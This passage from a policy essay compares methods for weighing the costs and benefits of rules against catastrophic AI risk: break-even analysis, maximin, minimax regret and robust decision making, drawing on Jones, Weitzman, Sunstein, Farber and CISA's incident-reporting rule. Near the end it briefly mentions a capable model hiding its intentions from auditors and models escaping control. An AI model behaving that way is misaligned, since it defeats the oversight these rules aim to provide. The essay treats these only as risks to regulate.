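| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he chose. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

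The results in which the best budget is zero matter as much as the average. Under the baseline assumptions, the first dollar of spending produces roughly $3 of benefit. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the first dollar would produce 60 cents, and the best budget would be zero. Nobody has good data on how effective this spending would be. The 65 per cent figure is the share of Jones's assumed cases in which substantial spending pays off, and it depends on the ranges he chose. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

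Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that society should be willing to give up a large share of consumption for safety, at least 10 per cent every year even at the low end of expert estimates of the risk. But they assume that this spending would eliminate the risk, whereas in Jones's baseline half the risk remains however much people spend. Their figure is better read as the value of complete safety if it could be bought.

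AI might also save lives, which affects how much risk is worth accepting. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers AI that would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who are not very averse to risk should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of death in exchange for that growth. More cautious people should accept 2 per cent or less, because they are already fairly rich and value more years of life over more consumption. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these cautious people should accept about 25 per cent, since a selfish person does not care whether they die of cancer or because of AI. The costs of a rule that delays AI should therefore include deaths that occur because cures arrive later.

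### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should spend more, and their argument doesn't rely on the value of future generations. They are responding to longtermists, who give great weight to the long-term future. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then almost any sacrifice today would be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would never accept a policy based on this reasoning, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies most of what longtermists want.

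They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Then:

1. Each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points, because such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people.
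2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit still exceeds the cost, even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

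The prices in this calculation are conservative, so the conclusion depends mostly on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend that number by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and arguing that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. Their estimate seems plausible for the whole package, but it rests on judgement. At most $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance, so the result provides little evidence about whether that part is worth its cost.

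Jones calculates an ideal budget and Shulman and Thornley evaluate a list of projects, but both find that a small chance of a huge disaster can justify large spending at the standard dollar values for reducing the risk of death. Neither evaluates a regulation such as a strict release rule, which, unlike funding for safety research, might keep a useful model off the market. An agency could cite their work to argue that the risk deserves attention, but it would still have to estimate the harm its own rule would prevent and the benefits it would delay.

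### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones's model and Shulman and Thornley's calculation each produce a finite number. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions under which the expected loss has no upper limit, so a cost-benefit analysis may not produce a stable answer.

Suppose that a disaster of size 1 has a 1 in 100 chance, and that each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster twenty times less likely. Successively larger disasters add 0.01, then 0.005, then 0.0025 to the expected loss, and the total never exceeds 0.02. If each tenfold increase instead makes a disaster only five times less likely, they add 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.04, and the total grows without limit. The rarest disasters then add the most to the expected loss, and researchers know the least about them. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of extreme events falls this slowly.

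Weitzman shows that fat tails can result from ordinary ignorance. In his model, the growth of people's consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Researchers must estimate the width from limited observations, so they must allow for it being much wider than it looks. This makes extreme losses more likely than if the width were known. The model also assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises very quickly as people approach starvation. The probability of an extreme loss falls more slowly than the harm rises, so the expected value of having a little more in the future becomes infinite.

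Weitzman avoided an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on the value of civilisation. But the result then depends heavily on that value and, he showed, can grow without limit as it rises. More data helps, but no finite amount fully removes the problem. He thought governments should judge case by case, and did not conclude that they should stop using cost-benefit analysis or ban everything dangerous. He admitted that he did not know how much more caution was right. His list of comparable dangers included "runaway computer systems", though he thought climate change was more serious.

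In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) disputes the theorem's assumptions, which would have society spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth was almost infinitely small. No real society behaves like this. If people consider extinction extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the infinite result disappears. He also shows that a fat tail produces this result only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk. When he looked at past collapses in consumption, the tail did not seem fat enough. *Testing the dismal theorem* reports that, in climate economics, two of three widely used models did not support the theorem, while a wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support.

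Weitzman replied that his mathematical form was somewhat arbitrary and that other forms would have similar implications. This is a fair answer to the complaint about infinity, since a finite estimate that changes a thousandfold depending on a guess about civilisation's value is not much more useful to an agency than an infinite one.

Nordhaus's more damaging objection is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be, not how much a particular policy would improve it. If no available policy can stop the worst asteroids, they make no difference to the choice between policies. Likewise, an enormous expected loss from AI does not justify an audit rule that would leave the worst outcomes just as likely. Strict rules might also create tail risks of their own, for instance if they let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

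Nordhaus also suggests checking whether the best policy keeps changing as rarer disasters are considered. An agency that writes building codes, for example, can plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 and 10,000 years. An AI agency could do the same with increasingly rare AI disasters. If a security rule's benefits exceed its costs when the agency counts only ordinary cyberattacks, the dispute about extinction does not matter much for that rule. If they exceed its costs only when the agency includes human extinction, readers should know this.

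### Whether agencies should publish rough numbers

Agencies often do not quantify benefits. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a study of education rules in which 71 per cent of impact analyses gave a dollar figure for costs but only 4 per cent did so for benefits. Of 30 major rules that OMB reviewed in the 2023 fiscal year, 36.7 per cent did not quantify either costs or benefits.

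In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner criticise agencies for justifying rules by benefits they never estimated. They want agencies to provide numbers, even rough ones. If an agency says only that the benefits are "important", nobody can tell whether they exceed the costs. The agency may adopt a bad rule because it imagines large benefits, or reject a good one because it treats unquantified benefits as zero. Once it publishes a number, other researchers can challenge the assumptions and collect better data.

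John Coates, a Harvard law professor, thinks this expects too much. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), he examined six major financial rules, including bank capital requirements meant to prevent financial crises, and found that precise and reliable quantification was not feasible. He worries that presenting a guess as a calculation hides the judgement behind it, and he especially opposes having courts enforce quantification. He would rely more openly on expert judgement.

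Financial rules are a good comparison for frontier AI rules because they are also meant to prevent rare disasters in a changing industry. In *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, Cochrane (2014) contrasts pollution rules, which control simple actions such as releasing a chemical, with financial rules, whose effects depend on how banks, markets and politicians react. AI developers would react too, by changing how they train models or where they sell them.

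Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, takes a position between these two. Although he supports quantification in general, he accepts in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the analysis is difficult or perhaps impossible when officials can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In such cases he turns to alternatives such as break-even analysis. Coates replied that this implicitly concedes his own point. Posner, in *John Coates on cost-benefit analysis of financial regulation*, concedes that the existing analyses in Coates's six cases were poor, but he still prefers better analysis to none.

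Coates is right to object to single numbers, because an agency that announced $412 million of benefits from preventing AI disasters would mislead almost every reader. His objection is weaker against a wide range with its assumptions listed, since readers can then see the judgement involved. But even rough estimates take work, and Farber (2022) warns in *Unquantified Benefits* that more analysis uses up scarce staff and delays rules, which does real damage if a rule has large net benefits. A two-page estimate may be enough for a reporting duty that costs little, but an agency that wants to delay every new model should do much more analysis.

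### The EPA's missing benefits

For years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the cost of pollution controls with the dollar value of the illness and deaths they prevented. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, it said these dollar values had implied more certainty than the evidence supported. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), the agency would stop calculating them while it looked for other methods, but would still estimate the reduction in pollution. It expected the rule to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons in 2032.

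Suppose, using invented figures, that the controls cost $5 million a year and that each ton avoided is worth $20,000 to $100,000 in better health. The benefits would be between $300,000 and $29.6 million, so the rule could produce anything from a net loss of $4.7 million to a net gain of $24.6 million. If the agency reports only the cost in dollars, it in effect treats these uncertain benefits as if they were known to be zero. Readers then see a loss of $5 million, which is worse than even the most pessimistic estimate.

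The omission did not determine the turbine limits, because the relevant part of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base them on the best available technology, taking cost into account, without requiring it to weigh that cost against the dollar value of better health. The FRONTIER Act sets no such test for most rules, so the comparison of costs and benefits under Executive Order 12866 could have more influence on what a frontier AI rule requires.

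The EPA also had far better evidence than an AI agency would have, since researchers have studied air pollution and health for decades. If uncertainty justifies dropping those benefits, it also justifies dropping every benefit of preventing an AI disaster. The cost of delaying AI products is very uncertain too, so the same reasoning would exclude it. An agency that leaves out one of these estimates because it is too uncertain should not present the other as reliable.

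## Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate how likely a disaster is can use break-even analysis instead. It starts with the rule's cost and calculates how likely the disaster would have to be for the rule's expected benefits to equal that cost.

### The formula

Let p be the yearly chance of a harm without the rule, L the loss if it happens, and f the fraction of the risk that the rule removes. The rule's expected benefit is then p × L × f a year. If the rule costs C a year, it breaks even when p × L × f = C, which gives:

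p = C ÷ (L × f)

If the real probability is higher than this, the benefits exceed the costs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit rule for frontier developers costs $200 million a year and removes 10 per cent of the risk of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the rule breaks even when the chance of disaster without it is 20 per cent a year, because 10 per cent of 20 per cent of $10 billion is $200 million. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the break-even chance is 0.2 per cent a year, or one disaster in 500 years.

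In the example, each death counts as a loss of $13 million, a little above the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. A disaster that killed one million people would then be a loss of $13 trillion.

The audits might also delay new models. The last column of the table adds $4 billion a year for this, roughly the earlier high estimate of the cost of delaying one large developer's model by 30 days.

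| Loss from one disaster | Break-even probability per year, audit costs only | With $4 billion of delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Two disasters a year | 42 disasters a year |
| $10 billion | 20% | 4.2 disasters a year |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| One million deaths ($13 trillion) | 0.015% | 0.32% |

The FRONTIER Act sets the minimum property damage for a catastrophe at $1 billion. Disasters that barely meet that threshold would justify this audit rule only if they happened about twice a year, so the case for the rule has to rest on much larger ones.

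The break-even probability depends most on the choice of disaster. Moving from a $10 billion loss to one million deaths divides it by 1,300. Adding the delay costs multiplies it by 21, and it would be ten times higher if the audits removed only 1 per cent of the risk. The value of a statistical life matters much less. Across the Department of Transportation's range of $7 million to $16.5 million, the break-even probability for one million deaths, excluding delay costs, varies only between about 0.012 and 0.029 per cent.

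An agency can also solve for the share of the risk that the audits must remove to break even. If it believes that a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.5 per cent chance each year, that share is 4 per cent, or 84 per cent if the audits also cause the delay. Most people would find 4 per cent plausible and 84 per cent absurd.

Most rules reduce more than one kind of harm, and their benefits should be added together. If a $10 billion cyberattack has a 5 per cent chance each year, the audits prevent $50 million of expected harm from it. Reducing the risk of the $1 trillion disaster then has to offset only the remaining $150 million of the audits' cost, so the disaster's break-even probability falls from 0.2 to 0.15 per cent. An agency that tests each disaster separately against the full cost will make the rule look worse than it is.

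### Terrorism and cyber incidents

Break-even analysis suits rules against terrorism because analysts can estimate the damage from a given attack much better than the chance that someone will attempt it. The Department of Homeland Security has used the method to compare a rule's costs with the expected impact of a terrorist attack or another extremely rare event, according to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024).

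CISA considered the same method in April 2024 for a proposed rule that resembles the FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents. The rule would require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, and to keep the related data for two years. CISA would analyse the reports and warn other companies about the attackers' methods.

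CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion between 2023 and 2033, of which industry would pay $1.44 billion and the government $1.18 billion. Discounted at 2 per cent, this comes to $244.6 million a year, with a range of $225.4 million to $415.4 million. Industry would spend about $1.06 billion of its share on becoming familiar with the rule and only $79 million on filing reports. The rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations, most of which would seldom have anything to report.

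CISA described the benefits only in words. It had some evidence that warnings work. A security company had found that CISA's alerts made quick repair of a software flaw nearly five times as likely. But CISA had no estimate of how many attacks the quicker repairs would prevent.

CISA explained break-even analysis at some length without publishing a break-even figure. It took its data on losses from a study of 1,893 cyber incidents between 2012 and 2021, and suggested comparing the rule's cost with a loss of $52 million, which was larger than 95 per cent of the losses in the study. Its reason was that companies would have to report only substantial incidents. Dividing the yearly cost of $244.6 million by this and three other figures that CISA cites gives very different results:

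| Loss per incident | What the figure represents | Incidents the rule must prevent each year |
|---|---|---|
| $266,000 | Typical incident (geometric mean) | About 920 |
| $25 million | Average incident | About 10 |
| $52 million | 95th percentile | 4.7 |
| $82 million | Median for business interruptions, from an earlier study | 3 |

At the top of CISA's cost range, the figure for $52 million incidents rises from 4.7 to 8.

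A target of preventing 4.7 incidents a year is hard to judge, so it is better to express the break-even point as a share of total losses. The 1,893 incidents cost an average of just over $25 million each, or at least $47 billion in total and $4.7 billion a year. The rule would break even if it reduced losses of that size by about 5 per cent. This estimate is rough because one incident caused about a quarter of the total and the study left out incidents whose costs nobody reported, but a security expert could judge whether 5 per cent is realistic.

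CISA lacked estimates of how much a substantial incident costs, how many to expect in a year, and how much early warning would reduce the damage, so it asked the public for them. Nobody outside the government can yet see how CISA used the answers. The agency sent the final rule to OIRA on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

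An AI agency's reporting rule would cost much less to comply with, because only a handful of companies would need to read it. But the agency would have no equivalent of the list of 1,893 past disasters to compare its break-even threshold with.

### Objections

The most obvious limitation is that calculating the yearly chance of disaster at which the audits break even, 0.2 per cent, provides no evidence about the actual chance. CISA accepts this, and describes the result as a "conditional justification" that shows which assumptions a rule depends on.

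Scholars disagree about how much agencies should rely on a break-even justification. Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) recommends that agencies with serious gaps in their knowledge ask how high a rule's benefits would have to be to justify its costs. The law professor Daniel Farber replied in *Breaking Bad?* (2014) that Sunstein would let the answer decide nearly every case in which agencies cannot fully quantify costs and benefits, whereas OMB's guidance treats it as only one aid to judgement.

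Sunstein thinks the method helps most when an agency knows an upper or lower limit for the benefits. If even the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost, for instance, the agency can go ahead without a precise estimate. Farber doubts that agencies can find reliable limits, since they turn to break-even analysis only when they know too little to make a single best estimate. He says agencies have often failed to imagine the worst cases, such as terrorists using passenger jets as weapons or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Groupthink, optimism and several years without an accident can each lead officials to set the upper limit too low. OIRA's staff are subject to the same biases.

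He also warns against asking only whether the risk is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Suppose an agency is 90 per cent sure that the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 0.05 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. The risk is probably well below the 0.2 per cent at which the audit rule breaks even. But the average chance is 0.545 per cent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 5), so the rule's expected benefits are more than twice its costs.

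When an agency does not know what a benefit is worth, Sunstein suggests comparing it with something that already has a price. He argues that it would be hard to value a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life. Farber answers that the value of a statistical life measures how much extra pay workers want for taking small risks, and a slightly cleaner lake could easily be worth more than that to a commercial fishery. An AI agency would face this problem with harms such as mass surveillance or the loss of human control over important decisions, because an official's feeling that such a harm must be worth less than a certain number of deaths does not measure its value.

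Break-even analysis can also make a decision look like a choice between the proposed rule and no rule. The Justice Department's standards for preventing rape in prisons passed their break-even test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter standards. The department refused, for reasons that Farber considers dubious.

This problem seems fixable, because an agency can calculate a threshold for each extra step. CISA considered having companies keep incident data for six months instead of two years, which would have saved about $18 million a year, but rejected the idea because longer storage helps investigators. At $52 million per incident, the extra 18 months of storage would have to prevent roughly one incident every three years to break even. The 2003 Circular already suggests using break-even analysis to find what would change which option is best.

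Two further problems are especially serious for frontier AI. One is that an agency can choose the disaster that gives the answer it wants. If the audits removed 10 per cent of the risk of a disaster that killed all 330 million Americans, they would break even at a yearly probability of about one in two million. Even with $4 billion of delay costs, a probability of one in 100,000 would be enough. Almost any rule can pass this test, and an opponent can make the same rule fail by considering only $10 billion cyberattacks.

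An agency may also have little support for its assumption about effectiveness. The audit example assumes that the rule removes 10 per cent of the risk whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $13 trillion, and this is probably its weakest assumption. An auditor may be fairly good at finding a security flaw that thieves could use to steal model weights, but much worse at noticing that a highly capable model is hiding its intentions. If the audits removed only 0.01 per cent of the risk of the very worst disasters, the thresholds for those disasters would be a thousand times higher.

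### Why use it anyway

The main defence of break-even analysis is that it makes visible the judgements officials have to make under any method. An agency that writes "the benefits of the audits justify their costs" has assumed something about the size of the risk and the skill of the auditors. If it publishes the threshold, a critic can reply that the auditors would catch 1 per cent of the problems rather than 10, and readers can see that this raises the threshold from 0.2 to 2 per cent. CISA quotes Sunstein's argument that stating these assumptions promotes accountability and lets officials test them again as new information arrives. Sunstein accepts that the method falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis because important numbers are missing.

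Farber is not convinced that break-even analysis leads to better decisions. He points out that Sunstein offers no experiments comparing it with other methods, and no later studies showing that the benefits of rules justified this way turned out to cover their costs. He also notes that some disclosure laws do not use it. American securities rules, for instance, let companies describe many uncertain risks in words and leave investors to judge them. A description in words might make officials think harder about unusual disasters than a single threshold would.

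Farber's objections are strong against using the threshold as a pass mark, but weaker against publishing it alongside a written description of the risk. He allows that break-even analysis may sometimes be a useful gauge. A published threshold also gives developers and members of the public who doubt an agency's reasoning something specific to challenge. They need that, whereas investors who dislike a company's description of its risks can sell their shares.

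Break-even analysis is more useful when a rule's threshold is low enough that most people accept the risk exceeds it. A reporting duty that costs $1 million a year and removes 1 per cent of the risk of a $10 billion disaster breaks even if the yearly probability of that disaster is 1 per cent. For a $1 trillion disaster, the break-even probability is 0.01 per cent. People who disagree widely about AI risk might all accept that the probability is at least this high, and they could then adopt the rule without settling their disagreement. A rule that delays every new model is much harder to agree on, because its threshold is likely to fall in the middle of the range that people dispute.

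### What an AI agency would have to publish

Break-even analysis can restrain an agency only if the agency publishes enough information for a rule to fail the test. The break-even probability alone is not enough, because officials can call almost any small percentage plausible. The agency should also state its own range for the real probability and explain where the range comes from.

Suppose the agency proposing the audit rule thinks that a $1 trillion disaster has a yearly chance of 0.1 to 1 per cent. With audit costs alone, the break-even threshold of 0.2 per cent falls inside this range, so the rule may or may not be worthwhile. With $4 billion of delay costs added, the threshold rises to 4.2 per cent, far above the range, and the rule is not worthwhile. Even at a probability of 1 per cent, the audits would prevent only $1 billion of expected harm a year, which would cover the audit costs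 and at most $800 million of delay. The agency would therefore have to show that auditors could do most of their work while developers were still testing, or drop the rule.

OIRA or Congress could set a short list of scenarios that agencies must use to analyze every frontier AI rule, from a costly cyberattack to a pandemic with millions of deaths. This would make it harder for an agency to pick a disaster that suits its conclusion. The agency could add other scenarios if it explained why. It should show the break-even threshold for each scenario, and then the combined result if the rule reduces several risks at once.

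Each scenario needs its own estimate of effectiveness, with a separate figure for each step by which an audit would prevent the harm. As a shortcut, the 2003 Circular suggests calculating how much a rule must reduce the probability of a catastrophe to break even. For the audit rule and a $1 trillion disaster, the answer is 0.02 percentage points a year ($200 million ÷ $1 trillion). This number is useful, but if an agency publishes nothing else, readers can't tell whether the agency expects a large risk to fall slightly or a small one to almost disappear.

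The agency should publish the same calculation for a weaker and a stricter version of the rule, along with the break-even probability for the stricter version's extra cost. Suppose more thorough audits cost $500 million a year and remove 15 per cent of the risk. Against a $1 trillion disaster, they break even at a yearly probability of about 0.33 per cent. But they cost $300 million more than the basic audits and remove only another 5 percentage points of the risk, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if the yearly probability is above 0.6 per cent. At a yearly probability of 0.4 per cent, the thorough audits pass the break-even test, but the basic ones are still the better choice.

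When the agency's range includes the threshold, as it does for the basic audits, the calculation is inconclusive and someone has to decide how much caution is right. Farber would look to the statute for guidance. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the EPA to include a margin of safety in its air quality standards. In a later essay, Farber describes a rule for which the EPA could not quantify some of the risks, so it relied on Congress's policy of protecting the most vulnerable people. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives no comparable instruction for most of its rules, so the Under Secretary would have to decide how cautious to be and defend that decision in the published analysis.

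## Methods for choosing when probabilities are disputed

Break-even analysis cannot settle a decision when the break-even probability falls within the range that experts dispute. An agency can then use several other methods, but these sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same rule, even with the same inputs.

Suppose, for example, that an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, and that pessimistic experts think it has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year while optimistic ones think 0.4 per cent. The agency considers the two groups equally likely to be right. A proposed rule that halves the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year if the pessimists are right (half of 5 per cent of $100 billion) and $0.2 billion if the optimists are.

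A rule that costs less than $0.2 billion a year is worth adopting whichever group is right, and one that costs more than $2.5 billion a year is not worth adopting in either case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) calls an option "dominated" if another option is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Nearly all researchers agree on discarding dominated options. Between $0.2 billion and $2.5 billion, neither adopting nor rejecting the rule dominates, and Dominitz and Manski hold that there are then several reasonable ways to choose but no single best one.

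### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

Let w(c, s) be the welfare that results from choosing option c when s is the true state of the world. Three common methods are:

- expected value: choose the c with the highest average of w(c, s), weighting each s by its probability
- maximin: choose the c with the highest value of min over s of w(c, s)
- minimax regret: choose the c with the lowest value of max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)], where d stands for any available option

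Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret a year later. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result any choice could have produced in the same circumstances.

The table applies the methods to the example for two possible costs of the rule. Each total is the expected harm plus the cost of the rule, in billions of dollars a year, so lower is better.

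| Price of the rule | Option | Total if 5% is right | Total if 0.4% is right | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | No rule | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| $1 billion | Rule | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.35 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| $1.6 billion | No rule | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| $1.6 billion | Rule | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.95 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

At $1 billion, all three methods favour the rule. At $1.6 billion, expected value and minimax regret favour having no rule, while maximin still favours the rule.

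Maximin ignores the possibility that the optimists are right, so the agency looks only at the 5 per cent column, where the rule is worth adopting at any cost up to $2.5 billion. Expected value with equal weights and minimax regret also count the money wasted if the optimists are right, and both reject the rule once its cost exceeds $1.35 billion. These two methods always agree when there are only two options and two equally likely states. If the agency instead gave the pessimists a 10 per cent chance of being right, the rule's average benefit would fall to $0.43 billion, and expected value would reject it even at a cost of $1 billion. Minimax regret, which doesn't use those weights, would still favour it.

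Minimax regret needs no weights, which seems a big advantage when experts disagree, but the agency still has to decide which states of the world to include. Suppose one more expert argues for a yearly probability of 20 per cent. If that expert is right, the rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year. Including this state raises the largest regret from having no rule at the $1.6 billion price from $0.9 billion to $8.4 billion, so the agency would now choose the rule under minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski warn against listing too few states out of false certainty and against listing so many that the agency disregards credible information. They have no general test for which states are realistic, so people who disagree about the probabilities may argue about the list instead.

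The result of minimax regret also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the agency adds a strict rule to the $1.6 billion comparison, one that costs $2.5 billion and removes 90 per cent of the risk. The largest regrets become $2 billion for no rule, $1.4 billion for the original rule and $2.14 billion for the strict one. Minimax regret now favours the original rule, whereas it favoured no rule before the agency added the strict rule, which is not itself chosen. An official who wanted the original rule could therefore get it by including an extreme alternative, which would not work if the agency ranked options by expected value.

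Maximin also depends on how the agency describes the worst case. In the table, the worst case is a world in which the yearly probability is 5 per cent. If the worst case is instead the disaster itself, the total is $100 billion without the rule and $101 billion with it, because the rule only halves the risk and the disaster can still happen. Maximin would then reject the rule however little it cost.

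*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret on a larger scale, to climate policy. It finds the best policy for each of several states of the world, tests each policy in all the other states, and chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. The result is faster emissions cuts. This analysis relied on climate models, and no comparable models exist for AI disasters. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that when the method relies on sample data, its guarantee covers the procedure for producing recommendations, not the particular recommendation that one set of data yields.

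### When maximin makes sense

Cass Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but allows exceptions. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) looks more closely at the hardest exception, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. He thinks AI may be such a case.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable under three conditions: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In his example, one option either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second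 option is clearly more sensible.

Some economists object that maximin assumes unlimited risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this because the objection relies on probabilities that the chooser does not have. He takes more seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often say that a risk is between, for instance, 1 and 5 per cent. He also worries about the condition that the chooser cares little about gains. Everyone would agree to avoid a catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing, but eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and income.

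Sunstein therefore recommends weighing how much worse the worst case is against what society loses by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could produce $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, lose $10 million. Maximin would support a ban, which seems absurd. In the two-probability example, the $1.6 billion rule improves the worst case by $0.9 billion but costs an extra $1.4 billion if the optimists are right. By this test, the case for maximin is weak. It would be much stronger if the disaster were human extinction and the rule cost the same.

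*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's related "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and concludes that governments may regulate existential risk without conclusive evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for proof, but it does not help much in choosing between a reporting duty and a ban, since both might count as intervention. Sunstein calls parts of his essay a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

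### Testing a rule under many assumptions

An agency can also find out which assumptions matter before it chooses a decision rule. In a sensitivity analysis, staff start with a best estimate, change one input and recalculate the result. The $1 billion rule has average net benefits of $0.35 billion. These rise to $1.5 billion if the pessimists are right and fall to -$0.8 billion if the optimists are right, so the probability clearly matters.

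Changing one input at a time can hide problems that arise when several change together. If the rule removes 40 per cent of the risk instead of 50, its average benefit is $1.08 billion and it still passes. If it costs $1.3 billion instead of $1 billion, it also passes. But if both happen, it loses $0.22 billion a year. Scenario analysis tests the rule in a plausible future where several inputs differ, such as one in which a shortage of auditors makes audits both expensive and poor. However, people tend to write only a handful of scenarios and may leave out an important one.

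Robust decision making extends this to thousands of futures. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method for problems on which the parties cannot agree about probabilities. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites both RAND's guide to it and a study by Mangin and colleagues that applied it to British state support for nuclear power. The analysts:

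1. list several candidate policies and a wide range for each uncertain input
2. use a computer model to test every policy under many combinations of inputs
3. look for the conditions under which each policy does badly
4. redesign the policies to handle those conditions, and test them again

Step 3 is easy to do by hand for the $1 billion rule. The rule costs more than it saves whenever the yearly probability multiplied by the share of the risk removed is below 1 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, the rule needs to remove only 20 per cent of the risk to break even, but at 2 per cent it must remove half. The agency might therefore start with cheaper audits and require thorough ones only for models that show dangerous abilities in testing.

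The result is a description of when each policy fails, and often a more adaptable policy. To choose among the policies, someone still has to decide how much failure is tolerable. If a rule fails in 30 per cent of the computer runs, that does not mean it has a 30 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts chose the ranges of values to test. The work also takes skilled staff and a model of how the rule operates. For a frontier AI rule, the model would contain a lot of guesswork, though opponents could at least test their own guesses in it.

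### Meeting a fixed target at the lowest cost

In cost-effectiveness analysis, the agency takes a goal as given, measures how far each option advances it, and compares costs. It doesn't have to put a price on the harm. Suppose Congress orders the agency to halve the risk of the disaster. If audits would do this for $1 billion a year and a security standard would do it for $1.4 billion, the agency should choose audits. Pessimists and optimists can agree on this, because the ranking is the same whether the risk starts at 5 per cent or 0.4 per cent.

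The method cannot show whether halving the risk is worth $1 billion. Ratios of cost to risk reduction can also mislead. A scheme for sharing incident reports might cost $100 million and remove 10 per cent of the risk. That is $10 million for each per cent removed, compared with $20 million for the audits, but the scheme falls far short of the target. If one rule mainly prevents cyberattacks while another mainly stops models from escaping control, the agency needs a way to weigh these harms against each other before it can compare the rules.

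Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a target of this kind for frontier AI. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival does not take the lead. It must make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is, so both must hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

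In Gan's main scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without new safety research. To comply, researchers must halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay of 12 months brings the time available to 30 months. Since 17.2 is 57 per cent of 30, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

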